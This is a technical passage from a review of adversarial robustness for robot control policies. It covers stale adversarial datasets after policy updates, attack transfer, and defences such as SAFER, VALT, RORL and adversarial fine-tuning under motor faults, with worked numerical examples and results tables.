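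In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained two encoders for drones. The first learns to represent the drone's state using privileged information about the attack, and the policy trains on its output. The second then learns to produce the same output from past sensor readings alone. They report that the method handles unfamiliar attacks better than conventional methods do. But the first stage needs attack data, and because the policy has to train along with the encoder, the method can't be added to a finished policy.

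The diffusion results leave open whether a denoiser needs adversarial examples. An engineer could instead train it on the same clean log with random noise added, which takes less computation than searching for the worst reading and requires no access to the policy. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Luu and colleagues trained a denoiser this way for comparison, so their tests can't separate the benefit of the adversarial examples from the benefit of having a denoiser.

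## Why adversarial data goes out of date when the policy changes

The denoisers in those tests protected frozen policies, but engineers often update the policies of robots in service. They might retrain a walking robot for a new floor or fine-tune it after a month of work. An adversarial dataset computed for the old policy may then poorly represent attacks on the new one. How much of the dataset remains useful depends on which parts of it came from the old policy.

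### What an update changes

The clean log contains the states that the old policy visited. If the new policy takes longer strides or leans further forward, the robot will spend time in positions that the log barely covers, even without an attack.

The most harmful false reading also depends on the policy, because an attack exploits how a particular network responds to each sensor. A reading that made the old policy swing a leg too far may hardly affect the new one.

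The critic's estimates also change, because they depend on the policy the robot follows after each action. If the new walker can recover from a hard push at the hip and the old one couldn't, the same action in the same state goes from disastrous to harmless, even though the physics hasn't changed.

*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2024) points out that the critic can also depend on the attack. One kind of critic, which includes any critic fitted to a clean log, estimates returns as if the attack stops after the current step. Another kind estimates them as if the attack continues, which allows a stronger attack because the estimates include the harm from later false readings.

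Some of the data stays valid after the policy changes. A recorded transition shows how the body moved after a given torque in a given state, and this remains true as long as the robot and the ground stay the same. A pair (ô, o) also remains a correct example for a denoiser, though it may no longer be a hard one. If the dataset stores the old policy's action as the correct response to ô, updating the policy can make that label wrong.

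### The worked example after an update

In the earlier example, the policy was a = 4x + y, the log contained the observation (0.10, −0.20), and the budget was 0.05. Suppose an update changes the policy to a = 4x − y:

| Observation given to the policy | Old action | Change from the old action at the true reading | New action | Change from the new action at the true reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
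| (0.10, −0.20), as recorded | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| (0.15, −0.15) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| (0.05, −0.25) | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| (0.15, −0.25) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| (0.05, −0.15) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The dataset stores (0.05, −0.25), the point found by the critic attack. Under the new policy, this point moves the action by 0.15, which is 60% of the 0.25 shift at the worst points. A stored action label would do more damage, because the old label is 0.20 and the new policy's action is 0.60. Retraining the policy on that label would introduce an error of 0.40, larger than any attack within the budget could cause at this observation.

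The same calculation works for any policy that multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. The worst attack moves every reading by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. An update that changes the size of the weights but none of their signs leaves the stored attack at full strength. If the walker's 17 weights were equally large and four of them changed sign, the stored attack would keep 9/17 of its strength, or 53%. If eight changed sign, it would keep 6%.

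Stored critic attacks can even become helpful. Suppose the new critic is Q = −(a − 0.5)², so the best action is now 0.5. On the true reading, the new policy outputs 0.60, for a score of −0.01. On the stored false reading, it outputs 0.45, for a score of −0.0025. The old attack now slightly improves the robot's behaviour, while a fresh search would find (0.15, −0.25), with a score of −0.1225.

A small update does less damage. Suppose the update moves the policy's action by at most η anywhere within the budget, and the stored attack used to cause the largest possible change, h. The stored attack still causes a change of at least h − 2η, and no new attack can cause more than h + 2η. It therefore keeps at least

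(h − 2η) / (h + 2η)

of full strength. With h = 0.25, that is at least 85% if η is 0.01, but the guarantee falls to 43% if η is 0.05.

### Adding a denoiser has a similar effect

Installing a denoiser also changes the target for an attacker who knows about it, even if the policy itself stays frozen.

To see this, return to the original policy, a = 4x + y, and suppose that y always equals −2x in normal operation, as it does at (0.10, −0.20). The policy-difference attack produces the two corners (0.15, −0.15) and (0.05, −0.25). Both move x and y by the same amount in the same direction, so x − y keeps its true value of 0.30. A denoiser can use this to undo both attacks exactly:

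den(x, y) = ((x − y)/3, −2(x − y)/3)

This denoiser also leaves clean readings unchanged, so its error on the training data is zero. But if the attacker reports (0.15, −0.25), the denoiser outputs (0.133, −0.267), and the policy's action becomes 0.267 instead of 0.20. This change of 0.067 is about a quarter of what the attacker could cause without the denoiser. The defence is still useful, but the stored data contains no example of the attacks that still work against it. Training on all four corners could reduce their effect a little. A denoiser that ignored x and worked out both readings from y would limit the change to 0.05, the smallest possible without a memory of earlier readings.

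The robustness regularizer of Xiong and colleagues partly addresses this problem because it attacks the denoiser and policy together. In the example, it would find (0.15, −0.25) and penalize the resulting change. But it uses only the policy-difference attack, so it doesn't search for the readings that a critic would rate as most harmful. It also leaves out the detector.

### What research on classifiers found

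Researchers working on classifiers, which sort images or records into categories, ran into the problem of outdated examples earlier. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), early forms of adversarial training generated new examples at every training step. In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), a classifier was retrained on a stored set of examples instead. This stopped about 90% of the attacks in that set, but an attacker could produce new ones without much difficulty.

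Repeating the process doesn't necessarily help. In each round, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) tuned a generative network to fool the current classifier, added 80,000 of the network's images to the training data, and trained the classifier until its accuracy was close to 100%. After 30 rounds, the retuned network could still fool the classifier with more than 80% of its images. The network had no ε-budget, so it had an almost endless supply of new images. An attacker who can change each of a walker's readings by only 0.1 has fewer options.

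Outdated examples can also be worse than none. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* trained a small neural network to predict from census records whether people had high incomes. The table gives its balanced accuracy when the attack budget was 0.3:

| Training | Balanced accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 63% |
| Fixed examples computed against an earlier model | 4% |
| Examples recomputed throughout training | 74% |

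Random guessing would score 50%, so the network trained on fixed examples did far worse than chance. It probably learned to recognize the fixed attack. That attack pushed high earners' records in one direction and low earners' in another, so the direction of the push revealed the correct answer. A new attack could push each record the other way and mislead the network. The denoiser in the worked example takes a similar shortcut when it relies on x and y always moving together.

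The recomputed examples in that study were also weak. The search that produced them took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a value by at most 0.10, a third of the change allowed in the test. Keeping the examples current seems to have mattered more than making them strong. But the result comes from a single dataset, and a denoiser may behave differently because it learns to restore readings rather than assign labels.

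Adversarial examples don't go out of date immediately. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) saved a copy of a classifier after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Examples computed against copies from neighbouring epochs scored above 0.93 on both of the paper's measures of transfer, where 1 means no loss of strength. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that attacks transferred less well between adversarially trained networks than between ordinary ones, so examples probably lose strength faster as a network becomes more robust.

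How much outdated data matters also depends on what the attacker knows. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compared training against a fixed set of attacks with training against an attacker that keeps adjusting. It found that neither was clearly better against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model. This makes sense because the attacker has to compute the attack against some other model, just as outdated data was computed against an earlier policy.

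### Attacks that transfer between robot policies

If attacks computed for one policy work on others, an old dataset might stay useful after an update. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks transfer between policies that had learned to control a simulated robot arm by copying human demonstrations. For each policy, they used the recorded demonstrations to compute a single perturbation to add to every camera image, then tried it on other policies trained for the same task.

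The table gives success rates for two types of policy. A plain network outputs an action directly, while a diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action. The last column shows success rates under a perturbation computed for a separately trained policy of the same type.

| Task and policy | No attack | Attack computed for this policy | Attack computed for another policy |
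|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, plain network | 97% | 7% | 77% |
| Lift a cube, diffusion | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Move a can, plain network | 76% | 0% | 2% |
| Move a can, diffusion | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Fit a nut on a rod, plain network | 50% | 0% | 7% |
| Fit a nut on a rod, diffusion | 96% | 1% | 12% |

Transfer was weak on the easiest task and strong on the other two. With random noise of the same size, the diffusion policy still succeeded at least 96% of the time on all three tasks, so noise alone doesn't explain the failures. A separately trained policy probably differs more from the original than an updated one would, which suggests old attacks could still work after many updates.

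Attacks would probably transfer less well on a robot like the walker, for several reasons. Kalra and colleagues designed each perturbation to work on every image, whereas an adversarial dataset contains a separate perturbation for each observation. Their policies all used the same type of image-processing network, and the attacker could alter more than 14,000 pixels rather than the walker's 17 readings. Success rates can also miss a loss of strength, because an attack on the can task that lost half its effect on the robot's actions might still ruin every attempt.

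Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. On the nut task, the perturbation computed for the diffusion policy cut the plain network's success rate to 4%, but the one computed for the plain network left the diffusion policy at 93%. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in image classifiers. Examples computed against classifiers trained by supervised learning cut the accuracy of most others below 10%, while those computed against classifiers trained by reinforcement learning left every target above 40%.

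The *ARB4WM* benchmark of Zhang and colleagues includes a test of how well perturbations from one agent transfer to others on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. Averaged over several attack budgets, the other agents fell about 76% short of the maximum score under perturbations from the most effective source agent, and about 55% short under those from a weaker one. These figures somewhat overstate the effect because they include any shortfall that exists without an attack.

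Attackers may not need a copy of the policy. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the attacker had recordings of safe behaviour and could practise in a matching environment, but had no access to the controller's network. Recordings of a different policy doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the target, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the safety costs they caused. The researchers suggest that the attack captures something about the task, though they didn't test transfer between tasks or between robots with different physics.

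These results are more useful to an attacker than to a defender, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that still works, while a defence has to withstand the worst one. In the worked example, the stored point still moves the new policy's action by 0.15, so it would count as a successful transfer. But training a denoiser on that point would leave out the two corners that now do the most harm.

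### Choosing what to refresh

After an update, the engineer can keep the old dataset, recompute the false observations on the old log, or record a new clean log:

| Choice | What it repairs | What stays out of date | New robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dataset | Nothing | Perturbations, critic and states | None |
| Recompute on the old log | Perturbations, and the critic in part | States | None |
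| Record a new log and recompute | Perturbations, critic and normal states | Nothing, but states reached only under attack are still missing | Hours or days without attack |

Keeping the dataset is reasonable after a very small update. Any stored action labels still need replacing, but this requires only running the new policy once on each original observation.

Recomputing the perturbations takes little time. A ten-step search over the walker's 10 million observations needs 100 million gradient calculations, which would take less than two minutes at an assumed rate of one million per second. A new log would need about 22 hours of simulated walking. The critic attack also needs an updated critic. The engineer can fit one to the old transitions, using the new policy's choice for the next action, but its estimates will be unreliable wherever the new policy chooses actions that the log doesn't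 contain.

Nakanishi and colleagues recompute false observations throughout training, as do Liu and colleagues in their 2023 method. In one version, the algorithm takes a stored state s and draws N possible false observations from the noise that the engineer expects in practice. It then selects one, s̃, with a probability proportional to

exp(−Q(s, π(s̃)) / α)

where Q(s, π(s̃)) is averaged over the policy's possible actions if the policy is random. A small α nearly always selects the most harmful candidate, while a large α makes the choice almost random. Unlike ATLA's learned adversary, this attacker needs no extra interaction with the environment.

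Correcting the states requires a new log. Outdated states matter even without an attack, because a denoiser may mistake the new policy's normal behaviour for an error. Suppose the updated policy, a = 4x − y, usually keeps y equal to −x. At the true reading (0.10, −0.10), the denoiser from the earlier example outputs (0.067, −0.133), so the robot's action is 0.40 instead of 0.50. A detector trained on the old log could make this worse by mistaking the new gait for an attack and switching on the denoiser.

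The denoiser can train on both the old and new logs, but the detector should probably train only on the new one, since it has to learn what is normal now.

### Testing whether the data is out of date

An engineer can measure the age of the perturbations without moving the robot. For a sample of logged observations, they compute the harm that each stored false reading does to the current policy, then search for the worst reading again and compare the two:

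strength kept = average harm from stored readings / average harm from fresh readings

In the worked example, the result is 60%. If the robot has a denoiser, both averages should be measured with the denoiser and policy running together. For the denoiser that undid both stored attacks, the result would be 0%, even though its training error was zero. A result above 100% means the new search failed to find the worst reading and needs more steps or starting points.

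Checking the states requires a short run of the new policy without an attack. The detector is useful for this check because it was trained on the old log. If its false alarm rate rose from 5% of observations under the old policy to 20% under the new one, its model of normal behaviour would no longer fit the robot. The run should include several episodes, since one unusual stride can set off many alarms in a row.

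The engineer can use the same run to test the critic, by comparing its estimate at each step with the discounted reward the robot received from then on. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because the critic attack also relies on estimates for actions the policy didn't take.

Recomputing the perturbations takes so little time that an engineer might as well do it after every update. The tests are more useful for deciding whether to retrain the denoiser and whether to use robot time to record a new log.

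## Simulated tests in which the policy is trained on perturbed data

An engineer who can recompute false readings after every policy update can train the policy itself on them, instead of freezing it and relying on a denoiser. This doesn't require attacking the robot. In simulation, one such method kept robots about as safe under attack as online adversarial training did. A simpler method, which used the same kind of false readings in a different part of the training, failed badly.

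### How SAFER trains a policy

SAFER, the 2023 method of Liu and colleagues, is for safe reinforcement learning, with its limit on safety cost. It repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy without an attack and add the recorded steps to a replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch from the buffer and update two critics. One, Q_r, estimates future reward, and the other, Q_c, estimates future safety cost.
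3. For each state in the batch, sample 32 or 64 actions from the policy and calculate how likely each one ought to be.
4. For each state, search within the attack budget for the false reading that would raise the estimated safety cost most.
5. Adjust the policy so that it favours the actions from step 3 on both the true reading and the false one.

The robot therefore keeps gathering experience throughout training, but it never acts on a false reading.

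Step 3 is a convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve reliably because it has no misleading local solutions. The answer has the form

q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp[(Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η]

where π is the current policy, λ is the price of safety cost in units of reward, and η controls how far the new probabilities can move from the old ones. The algorithm chooses λ and η so that the average cost stays within the limit and the KL divergence from the current policy stays below a threshold.

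For example, suppose a car's policy is equally likely to drive slowly, at medium speed or fast. The estimated rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and the estimated safety costs are 0, 0 and 4. With λ and η both equal to 1, the probabilities become 26%, 70.5% and 3.5%. Without the safety costs, the probability of driving fast would be 67%.

Now suppose a false reading makes the car seem slower than it is, so the current policy would speed up. In step 5, the policy still learns to drive fast only 3.5% of the time on that reading. The target comes from the true state, so it stays correct however the attack changes the reading. The algorithm also recalculates the target with the latest critics, which avoids the outdated action labels that a stored adversarial dataset can contain.

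The paper gives two descriptions of how often the algorithm recomputes the false readings. In the main text, it recomputes them before every policy update. In the appendix, it computes them once per batch and then updates the policy 6 to 15 times, which still leaves them little time to go out of date.

### Safety and reward under attack

Liu and colleagues tested SAFER on four simulated tasks. A ball and a car had to circle inside a region narrower than the circle that would earn the most reward, while a drone and an ant had to run between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. Each step outside the permitted region or over the speed limit added 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps, with a cost limit of 5 per episode.

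The table compares SAFER with CVPO (the undefended algorithm it builds on) and ADV-PPOL (the online adversarial training from the same group's 2022 paper). Each cell gives the reward, then the safety cost. The figures come from five training runs and 50 test episodes, and are averaged over three conditions: no attack, the attack that maximizes estimated cost, and the attack that maximizes estimated reward.

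| Task | CVPO, no defence | ADV-PPOL, attacked in training | SAFER, not attacked in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 629 / 21.91 | 527 / 1.16 | 632 / 0.82 |
| Car-Circle | 276 / 32.11 | 307 / 0.25 | 302 / 0.14 |
| Drone-Run | 363 / 44.93 | 276 / 0.68 | 208 / 0.44 |
| Ant-Run | 695 / 83.84 | 650 / 0.62 | 522 / 0.83 |

SAFER removed nearly all the safety cost the attacks caused. Its cost was lower than ADV-PPOL's on three tasks, but the differences are too small to rank the two methods. In Car-Circle, for instance, the standard deviations were 0.76 for SAFER and 1.08 for ADV-PPOL, several times the difference in cost.

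The differences in reward are larger. SAFER earned 25% less than ADV-PPOL in Drone-Run, 20% less in Ant-Run, about the same in Car-Circle, and 20% more in Ball-Circle. SAFER also reduced reward when there was no attack. The drone then earned 193 with SAFER and 347 with undefended CVPO, a loss of 44%.

A weakness of these tests is that SAFER trained against one of the two attacks, the cost-maximizing one. The other attack uses the same search with a different critic. Neither is a learned adversary, and an inaccurate critic would make both the training examples and the test attacks too mild. The results show that SAFER can match online training against attacks of this type, but one method might do better than the other against a stronger attacker.

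### Safety violations during training

Liu and colleagues also plotted the highest reward each method had reached against the total safety cost it had accumulated in training. On every task, SAFER reached the same reward as the PPO-based methods at a much lower total cost. They report this result only as curves on a logarithmic scale.

SAFER differs from ADV-PPOL in two ways that could explain the saving. It doesn't attack the robot, and it reuses old experience, whereas PPO discards each batch after learning from it. Including undefended CVPO in the comparison would have helped to separate the two effects.

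A lower safety cost doesn't mean less robot time. SAFER trained for 600 to 900 rounds and ADV-PPOL for 250 to 500, although the rounds may differ in length. SAFER's training also still carries some danger, because a policy trained from scratch breaks safety rules on its own while it learns. Starting from a policy that is already safe could avoid some of these violations, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

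### The parts of SAFER that matter

To find out which parts of step 5 were necessary, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time. The cells again give average reward, then average cost:

| Version | Ball-Circle | Car-Circle | Drone-Run | Ant-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAFER | 632 / 0.82 | 302 / 0.14 | 208 / 0.44 | 522 / 0.83 |
| No training on true readings | 165 / 0 | 11 / 2.54 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 0.06 |
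| No limit on how far false readings may change the actions | 545 / 5.77 | 361 / 23.53 | 92 / 0 | 146 / 1.58 |
| No target actions for false readings | 536 / 1.23 | 284 / 1.99 | 172 / 0.51 | 179 / 0.52 |

Without training on true readings, the robots barely learned their tasks. Liu and colleagues explain this with a proof that two different policies can behave identically under attack. Two true states can share a false reading, so a policy that has learned the right response to the false reading may still respond wrongly in either true state. The low costs in that row do not show that the training worked, since a robot that hardly moves seldom breaks a speed limit.

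The limit on changes in action did most to keep the car safe. It is a threshold on the KL divergence between the policy's actions on true and false readings, and engineers can adjust it to trade safety against reward. In Car-Circle, a threshold of 0.01 gave a worst-case cost of 0 and a reward of 245. Raising it to 0.02 increased the reward to 380 and the cost to only 0.65, far below the cost limit of 5. At 0.09, the cost reached 5.76 and the reward fell to 333. For the ant, loosening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.12 raised the cost from 0.15 to 12.02 and hardly changed the reward.

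The last row of the table is surprising. Without target actions, SAFER uses false readings mainly to discourage the policy from changing its actions, as Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty does. Yet a PPO policy with that penalty had average costs of 3 to 49 on the four tasks, even when its false readings came from the same cost-maximizing attack.

One possible reason is that the PPO version used more outdated false readings. Liu and colleagues describe it as computing them once per batch and then making up to 80 policy updates, or 160 for the ant, compared with at most 15 for SAFER. Another possible reason is that SAFER automatically adjusts the strength of the penalty to stay near the threshold, while the PPO version uses a fixed weight. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

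### Two ways of using false readings that failed

Liu and colleagues also tried a much simpler approach, which they call ADV-EM-CVPO. They took recorded steps from the replay buffer, replaced each observation with a newly computed false one, and ran the unmodified CVPO algorithm on the result. Another variant, ADV-CVPO, followed ADV-PPOL by attacking the robot while it gathered data and storing the false observations in the buffer.

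| Task | ADV-EM-CVPO, recorded data altered | ADV-CVPO, robot attacked | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 319 / 26.35 | 11 / 0.04 | 632 / 0.82 |
| Car-Circle | 21 / 14.02 | 0.5 / 0 | 302 / 0.14 |
| Drone-Run | 289 / 40.57 | 272 / 52.70 | 208 / 0.44 |
| Ant-Run | 515 / 16.21 | 322 / 74.13 | 522 / 0.83 |

ADV-CVPO and ADV-EM-CVPO both failed on every task. With ADV-CVPO, the ball and car earned almost no reward, and the drone and ant were as unsafe, or nearly as unsafe, as undefended ones. ADV-EM-CVPO was unsafe even without an attack, with costs between 13 and 22 on the four tasks, while the cost of undefended CVPO never exceeded 0.85.

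The paper doesn't explain these failures. Outdated attacks could have contributed to ADV-CVPO's failure, because its buffer held false readings aimed at earlier policies, but they can't explain the failure of ADV-EM-CVPO, which computed its false readings just before using them.

A more likely cause is that the false readings distorted what the critics learned. Suppose a walker is tilting forward, applies a torque and falls. If the engineer replaces the recorded observation with one of an upright walker, the critic learns that the same torque would topple an upright walker, which may be untrue. The altered records also paired a false current observation with a true next one. The critic therefore trained on false readings, but its updates relied on its own estimates for true readings, on which it hadn't trained. ADV-CVPO stored the same mixture. ADV-PPOL, which worked, used false readings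 for both the current and next observations.

SAFER avoids the problem by giving false readings only to the policy. Its critics and its calculation of good actions use the true states. An engineer with an adversarial dataset can do the same, because the dataset pairs every false reading with the original.

Random noise was not an adequate substitute for a search. Adding noise while CVPO gathered data reduced the average cost from 32 to 3 in Car-Circle, but also reduced the reward by a third. The cost remained at 38 in Drone-Run and rose from 84 to 92 in Ant-Run.

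### VALT's single critic for robot and attacker

SAFER's critics leave out the harm from later attacks. The critic in VALT (Virtual Alternative Training), the 2025 method of Nakanishi and colleagues, includes it. Leaving out terms that keep the policy and the attack partly random, each recorded step gives the critic the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s̃′))

where s′ is the true next state and s̃′ is a false reading of it. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the action the policy would choose in the next state is worth 50 on the true reading but 40 on the false one. The usual target would be 50.5, and VALT's is 40.6. Repeating this over many steps carries the expected harm of later attacks back to earlier actions. The policy can then learn to avoid situations in which a false reading would be disastrous. Nakanishi and colleagues compare this to choosing a wide bridge over a narrow one in fog.

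The same critic, with its sign reversed, also guides the attacker, and it can learn from old data.

Nakanishi and colleagues tested two versions. With a fixed probability, VALT-EPS uses the worst false reading that a gradient search can find, and otherwise it uses a random one within the budget. VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce false readings, with more harmful ones more likely.

In these tests, the robot acted under attack for at least part of its training, although the target does not require it. This was presumably done so that the buffer would contain some of the states an attacked robot reaches. When the ant acted only on false readings, VALT-SOFT became too pessimistic to learn properly.

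The table shows the reward without an attack, then the lowest average reward under any of the attacks, which included learned adversaries. VALT builds on the SAC algorithm. For each method, the researchers ran the policy from the median training run for 20 test episodes.

| Robot | SAC, no defence | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | ATLA with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 5,082 / 3,504 |
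| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 3,484 / 1,806 |
| Walker | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 3,948 / 2,359 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 | 5,433 / 2,408 |

VALT-SOFT beat ATLA on all four robots, although ATLA used between about 7 and 20 times as many steps. The margins on the half-cheetah and the ant were small. With either version of VALT, the half-cheetah also lost almost half of the reward it earned when not under attack.

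The smoothness penalty requires no attacked runs, so it is the most relevant comparison for an engineer who wants to avoid them. It did about as well as VALT on the hopper and slightly better on the walker, but much worse on the half-cheetah and the ant. This could mean that training those two robots required experience under attack, or that it required a critic that accounts for later attacks, which the smoothness penalty lacks.

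Another result in the same tests counts against the first explanation. An ant policy trained using PPO with the smoothness penalty scored 3,196 points under its worst attack, more than VALT or ATLA, although it needed 10 million steps. SAC combined with a separately trained attacker also gained little from extra attacked experience. It used 5 to 10 million more steps than VALT, but its worst score was lower than VALT-EPS's on every robot.

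VALT's critic may also be useful for generating adversarial datasets. For the undefended half-cheetah, the critic attack cut the score to 3,424 points, while the best learned adversary cut it to −51. For the half-cheetah trained with VALT-EPS, the critic attack was the most harmful. Nakanishi and colleagues found that attacks using such critics were often nearly as harmful as an optimal adversary. An engineer with such a critic could therefore find harmful readings without training an attacker. If the critic were trained only on a clean log, however, its estimates for states missing from the log would still be guesses.

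### Training on a fixed dataset

SAFER and VALT can correct a critic's mistakes by gathering new experience, but an offline reinforcement learning algorithm can't. If its critic wrongly gives a high value to an action that the dataset doesn't contain, the policy learns to choose that action, and the robot never tries it during training. False readings add to this risk because they can also give the critic inputs that the dataset doesn't contain.

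In 2022, Yang, Bai and colleagues, in *RORL*, proposed a method that deals with both problems. They first showed that the critic of CQL, a popular offline algorithm, changed its estimates sharply when a small attack altered a walker's readings. Making the critic smoother would reduce these jumps, but it could also spread a high value from a safe state to a dangerous one nearby. RORL therefore treats the two directions of error differently. If Δ is the critic's estimate on the false reading minus its estimate on the true one, the penalty is

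(1 − τ)Δ² when Δ is positive, and τΔ² when Δ is negative

with τ no larger than 0.5. With τ = 0.2, overestimating by 2 gives a penalty of 3.2, while underestimating by 2 gives only 0.8.

RORL also trains several critics and lowers their estimates where they disagree, since disagreement suggests thin data. A separate penalty discourages the policy from changing its actions in response to false readings. These measures didn't reduce performance in tests without an attack. When trained on data from a partly trained walker, RORL scored 102 on a scale where 100 is expert behaviour, compared with 93 for the best earlier method tested. Yang and colleagues report that it also withstood attacks better than other methods that use several critics.

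In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues tested simpler defences in TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Their actor defence is a smoothness penalty, (π(s̃) − π(s))², where s̃ is a false reading of the state s. Their critic defence applies the same kind of penalty to the critic's estimate, (Q(s̃, a) − Q(s, a))².

Across three simulated robots and three kinds of dataset, the average score was 0.87 without an attack and 0.53 under attack with no defence. The actor defence raised the score under attack to 0.57 and the critic defence raised it to 0.55, so the better defence recovered only about an eighth of the loss. The paper reports these improvements as 11% and 10%, but they are 8% and 4% when calculated from its scores.

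How much the defences helped depended heavily on the quality of the data. For the walker trained on a mix of expert and mediocre behaviour, the actor defence raised the score under the critic attack from 44 to 70, and the critic defence raised it to 60. With data from the replay buffer of a policy still in training, the average score over the three robots under the same attack was 21 without a defence and 19 with either defence.

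Smoothing the critic can help only indirectly, through its influence on the policy during training, because a false reading doesn't change the true value of an action. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the offline critic may be too inaccurate to guide an attack. If so, the policy may look robust until it faces an attacker with a better critic.

### Fine-tuning under motor faults

A policy can also train on a fixed dataset first and face disturbances afterwards. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) tests this approach, but with disturbances to the robot's motors instead of its observations. If the policy commands a torque a, the motor delivers a + δa, where δ stays fixed for the episode and can differ between motors. For a worn motor that delivers 30% less torque, δ is −0.3.

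Ayabe and colleagues argue that many offline algorithms are badly suited to such faults because they keep the policy close to the recorded actions. To get a torque of 0.5 from the weakened motor, the policy must command 0.71. If the data for that state contains only commands near 0.5, the algorithm will discourage the correction the robot needs.

Their method removes the restriction after offline training and lets the robot practise with faulty motors for a million steps. An evolutionary algorithm finds harmful faults for the offline policy beforehand. The robot then meets these faults with a probability of 0.5 for the hopper and 0.1 for the half-cheetah and ant. The table gives scores with healthy motors, then with adversarial faults, on a scale where 100 is expert behaviour:

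| Robot | Offline training only | Fine-tuned without faults | Fine-tuned with random faults | Fine-tuned with adversarial faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111 / 14 | 89 / 17 | 103 / 57 | 84 / 84 |
| Half-cheetah | 97 / 12 | 93 / 41 | 94 / 52 | 90 / 55 |
| Ant | 120 / −21 | 128 / 33 | 134 / 56 | 130 / 92 |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped the half-cheetah and the ant but hardly the hopper, so extra training alone wasn't enough. Training on random faults produced much of the improvement, and nearly all of it for the half-cheetah. This differs from the results with false observations, where random noise was a weak substitute for an attack. A likely reason is that each random fault lasts a whole episode, so its effects accumulate instead of cancelling out.

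The adversarial faults helped, although the researchers computed them for the offline policy and didn't update them as the policy changed. A fault in a few motors has far fewer possible forms than a false reading for every observation, so a fixed set of faults may cover the possibilities better. The tests used newly generated faults, but the paper's main text doesn't specify whether these targeted the fine-tuned policy or the offline one. If they targeted the offline policy, the fine-tuned policies may have weaknesses that the tests didn't find.

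At 50 actions per second, a physical robot would take about five and a half hours to complete a million steps. The hopper would have faulty motors for roughly half of that time, and the other two robots for about half an hour. Ayabe and colleagues also tried adjusting the probability of a fault during training, raising it when the robot's score improved and lowering it when the score fell. After three million steps, the half-cheetah scored 75 with adversarial faults, compared with 55 after one million steps at a fixed probability, and it also did slightly better with healthy motors. The hopper's score with faults fell slightly to 82, but its score with healthy motors rose from 84 to 98.

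## What tests on physical robots show

Nearly all the results so far come from simulation. In the physical tests closest to offline generation, researchers alter a robot's recordings, then check on the robot whether the alterations predicted its failures or helped prevent them.

### Predicting failures from edited images

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which changes to a robot's surroundings would make it fail, without setting up every change on hardware. Red teaming means searching a system for weaknesses as an opponent would. Their robot arm used an overhead camera and a wrist camera to pick up objects from a table. They trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations, and each succeeded in about 65% of attempts under normal conditions.

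Their method, RoboART, makes a prediction for each change in five steps:

1. Take images from the start of recorded episodes that the policy didn't train on.
2. Have an image-editing model make the change, such as adding a bin or turning the light blue. It produces four versions of each image, and a second model picks the best or rejects them all.
3. Run the policy on each edited image and read out its embedding, a list of numbers inside the network that summarizes what the policy sees.
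4. Calculate an anomaly score, which measures how far the embedding is from those of normal images.
5. Flag every image whose score exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of images not flagged.

For an observation o with embedding φ(o), the score is

score(o) = average of [1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))] over the k normal images oᵢ most similar to o

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and k was 5 for one policy and 10 for the other. The threshold is set so that the share of normal images flagged matches the normal failure rate, here about 35%. If 90 of 100 edited images then exceed it, the predicted success rate is 10%. This calibration matches only the totals, so the flagged images needn't be the ones from which the robot would fail.

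Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 hardware trials, with at least 20 for each policy in each of twelve conditions. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, four objects that partly hid others, a person standing near the table, and a different table height. The average gap between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The predicted and real rankings of the conditions correlated at 0.8 and 0.7 respectively.

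The paper describes these gaps as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which is fair for the first policy but generous for the second. Even a perfect prediction would differ from a success rate measured over 20 trials by up to 0.09 on average, and the second policy's gap of 0.19 is about twice that.

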